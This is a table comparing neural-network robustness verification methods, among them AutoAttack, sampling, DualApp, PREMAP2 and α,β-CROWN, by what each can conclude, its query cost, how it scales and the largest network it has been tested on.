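The costs in this table come from different machines, networks and properties, so they can't be compared between rows. "Largest network" means the largest one mentioned so far for that family.

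| Method family | What it can conclude | Cost of one query | Growth with inputs and depth | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Not robust | AutoAttack: up to 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes | Each pass takes longer in a deeper network, and counterexamples may be harder to find | ImageNet classifiers |
| Uniform sampling | Unsafe share is below a chosen limit, with a stated confidence | 4,603 forward passes for a limit of 0.1% at 99% confidence | The number of samples stays the same | ResNet50 |
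| Output regions (UR4NNV) | Not robust | About 0.13 s per run on ACAS Xu | A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners | ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters |
| Relaxation guided by samples (DualApp) | Robust | 0.8 to 44 s in the examples above | Samples cover less of each range as inputs increase, and bounds loosen with depth | Eight-layer convolutional network |
| Safe input regions (PREMAP2) | Part of the region is safe | 21 s to 10 minutes on control tasks | The number of pieces can double with each undecided neuron | Traffic-sign network with 28,800 activations in its first layer |
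| Sampled neuron ranges (PT-LiRPA) | Probably robust, but with no established confidence | 1.3 to 3.5 times CROWN's time | Samples miss more of each range as inputs increase, and errors can add up over neurons | TinyImageNet residual network |
| Attack with branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | Robust or not robust, if it finishes | CIFAR-100: about 1 s to refute, mostly 17 to 30 s to prove | The number of parts can double with each undecided neuron | VGG16, 138 million parameters |
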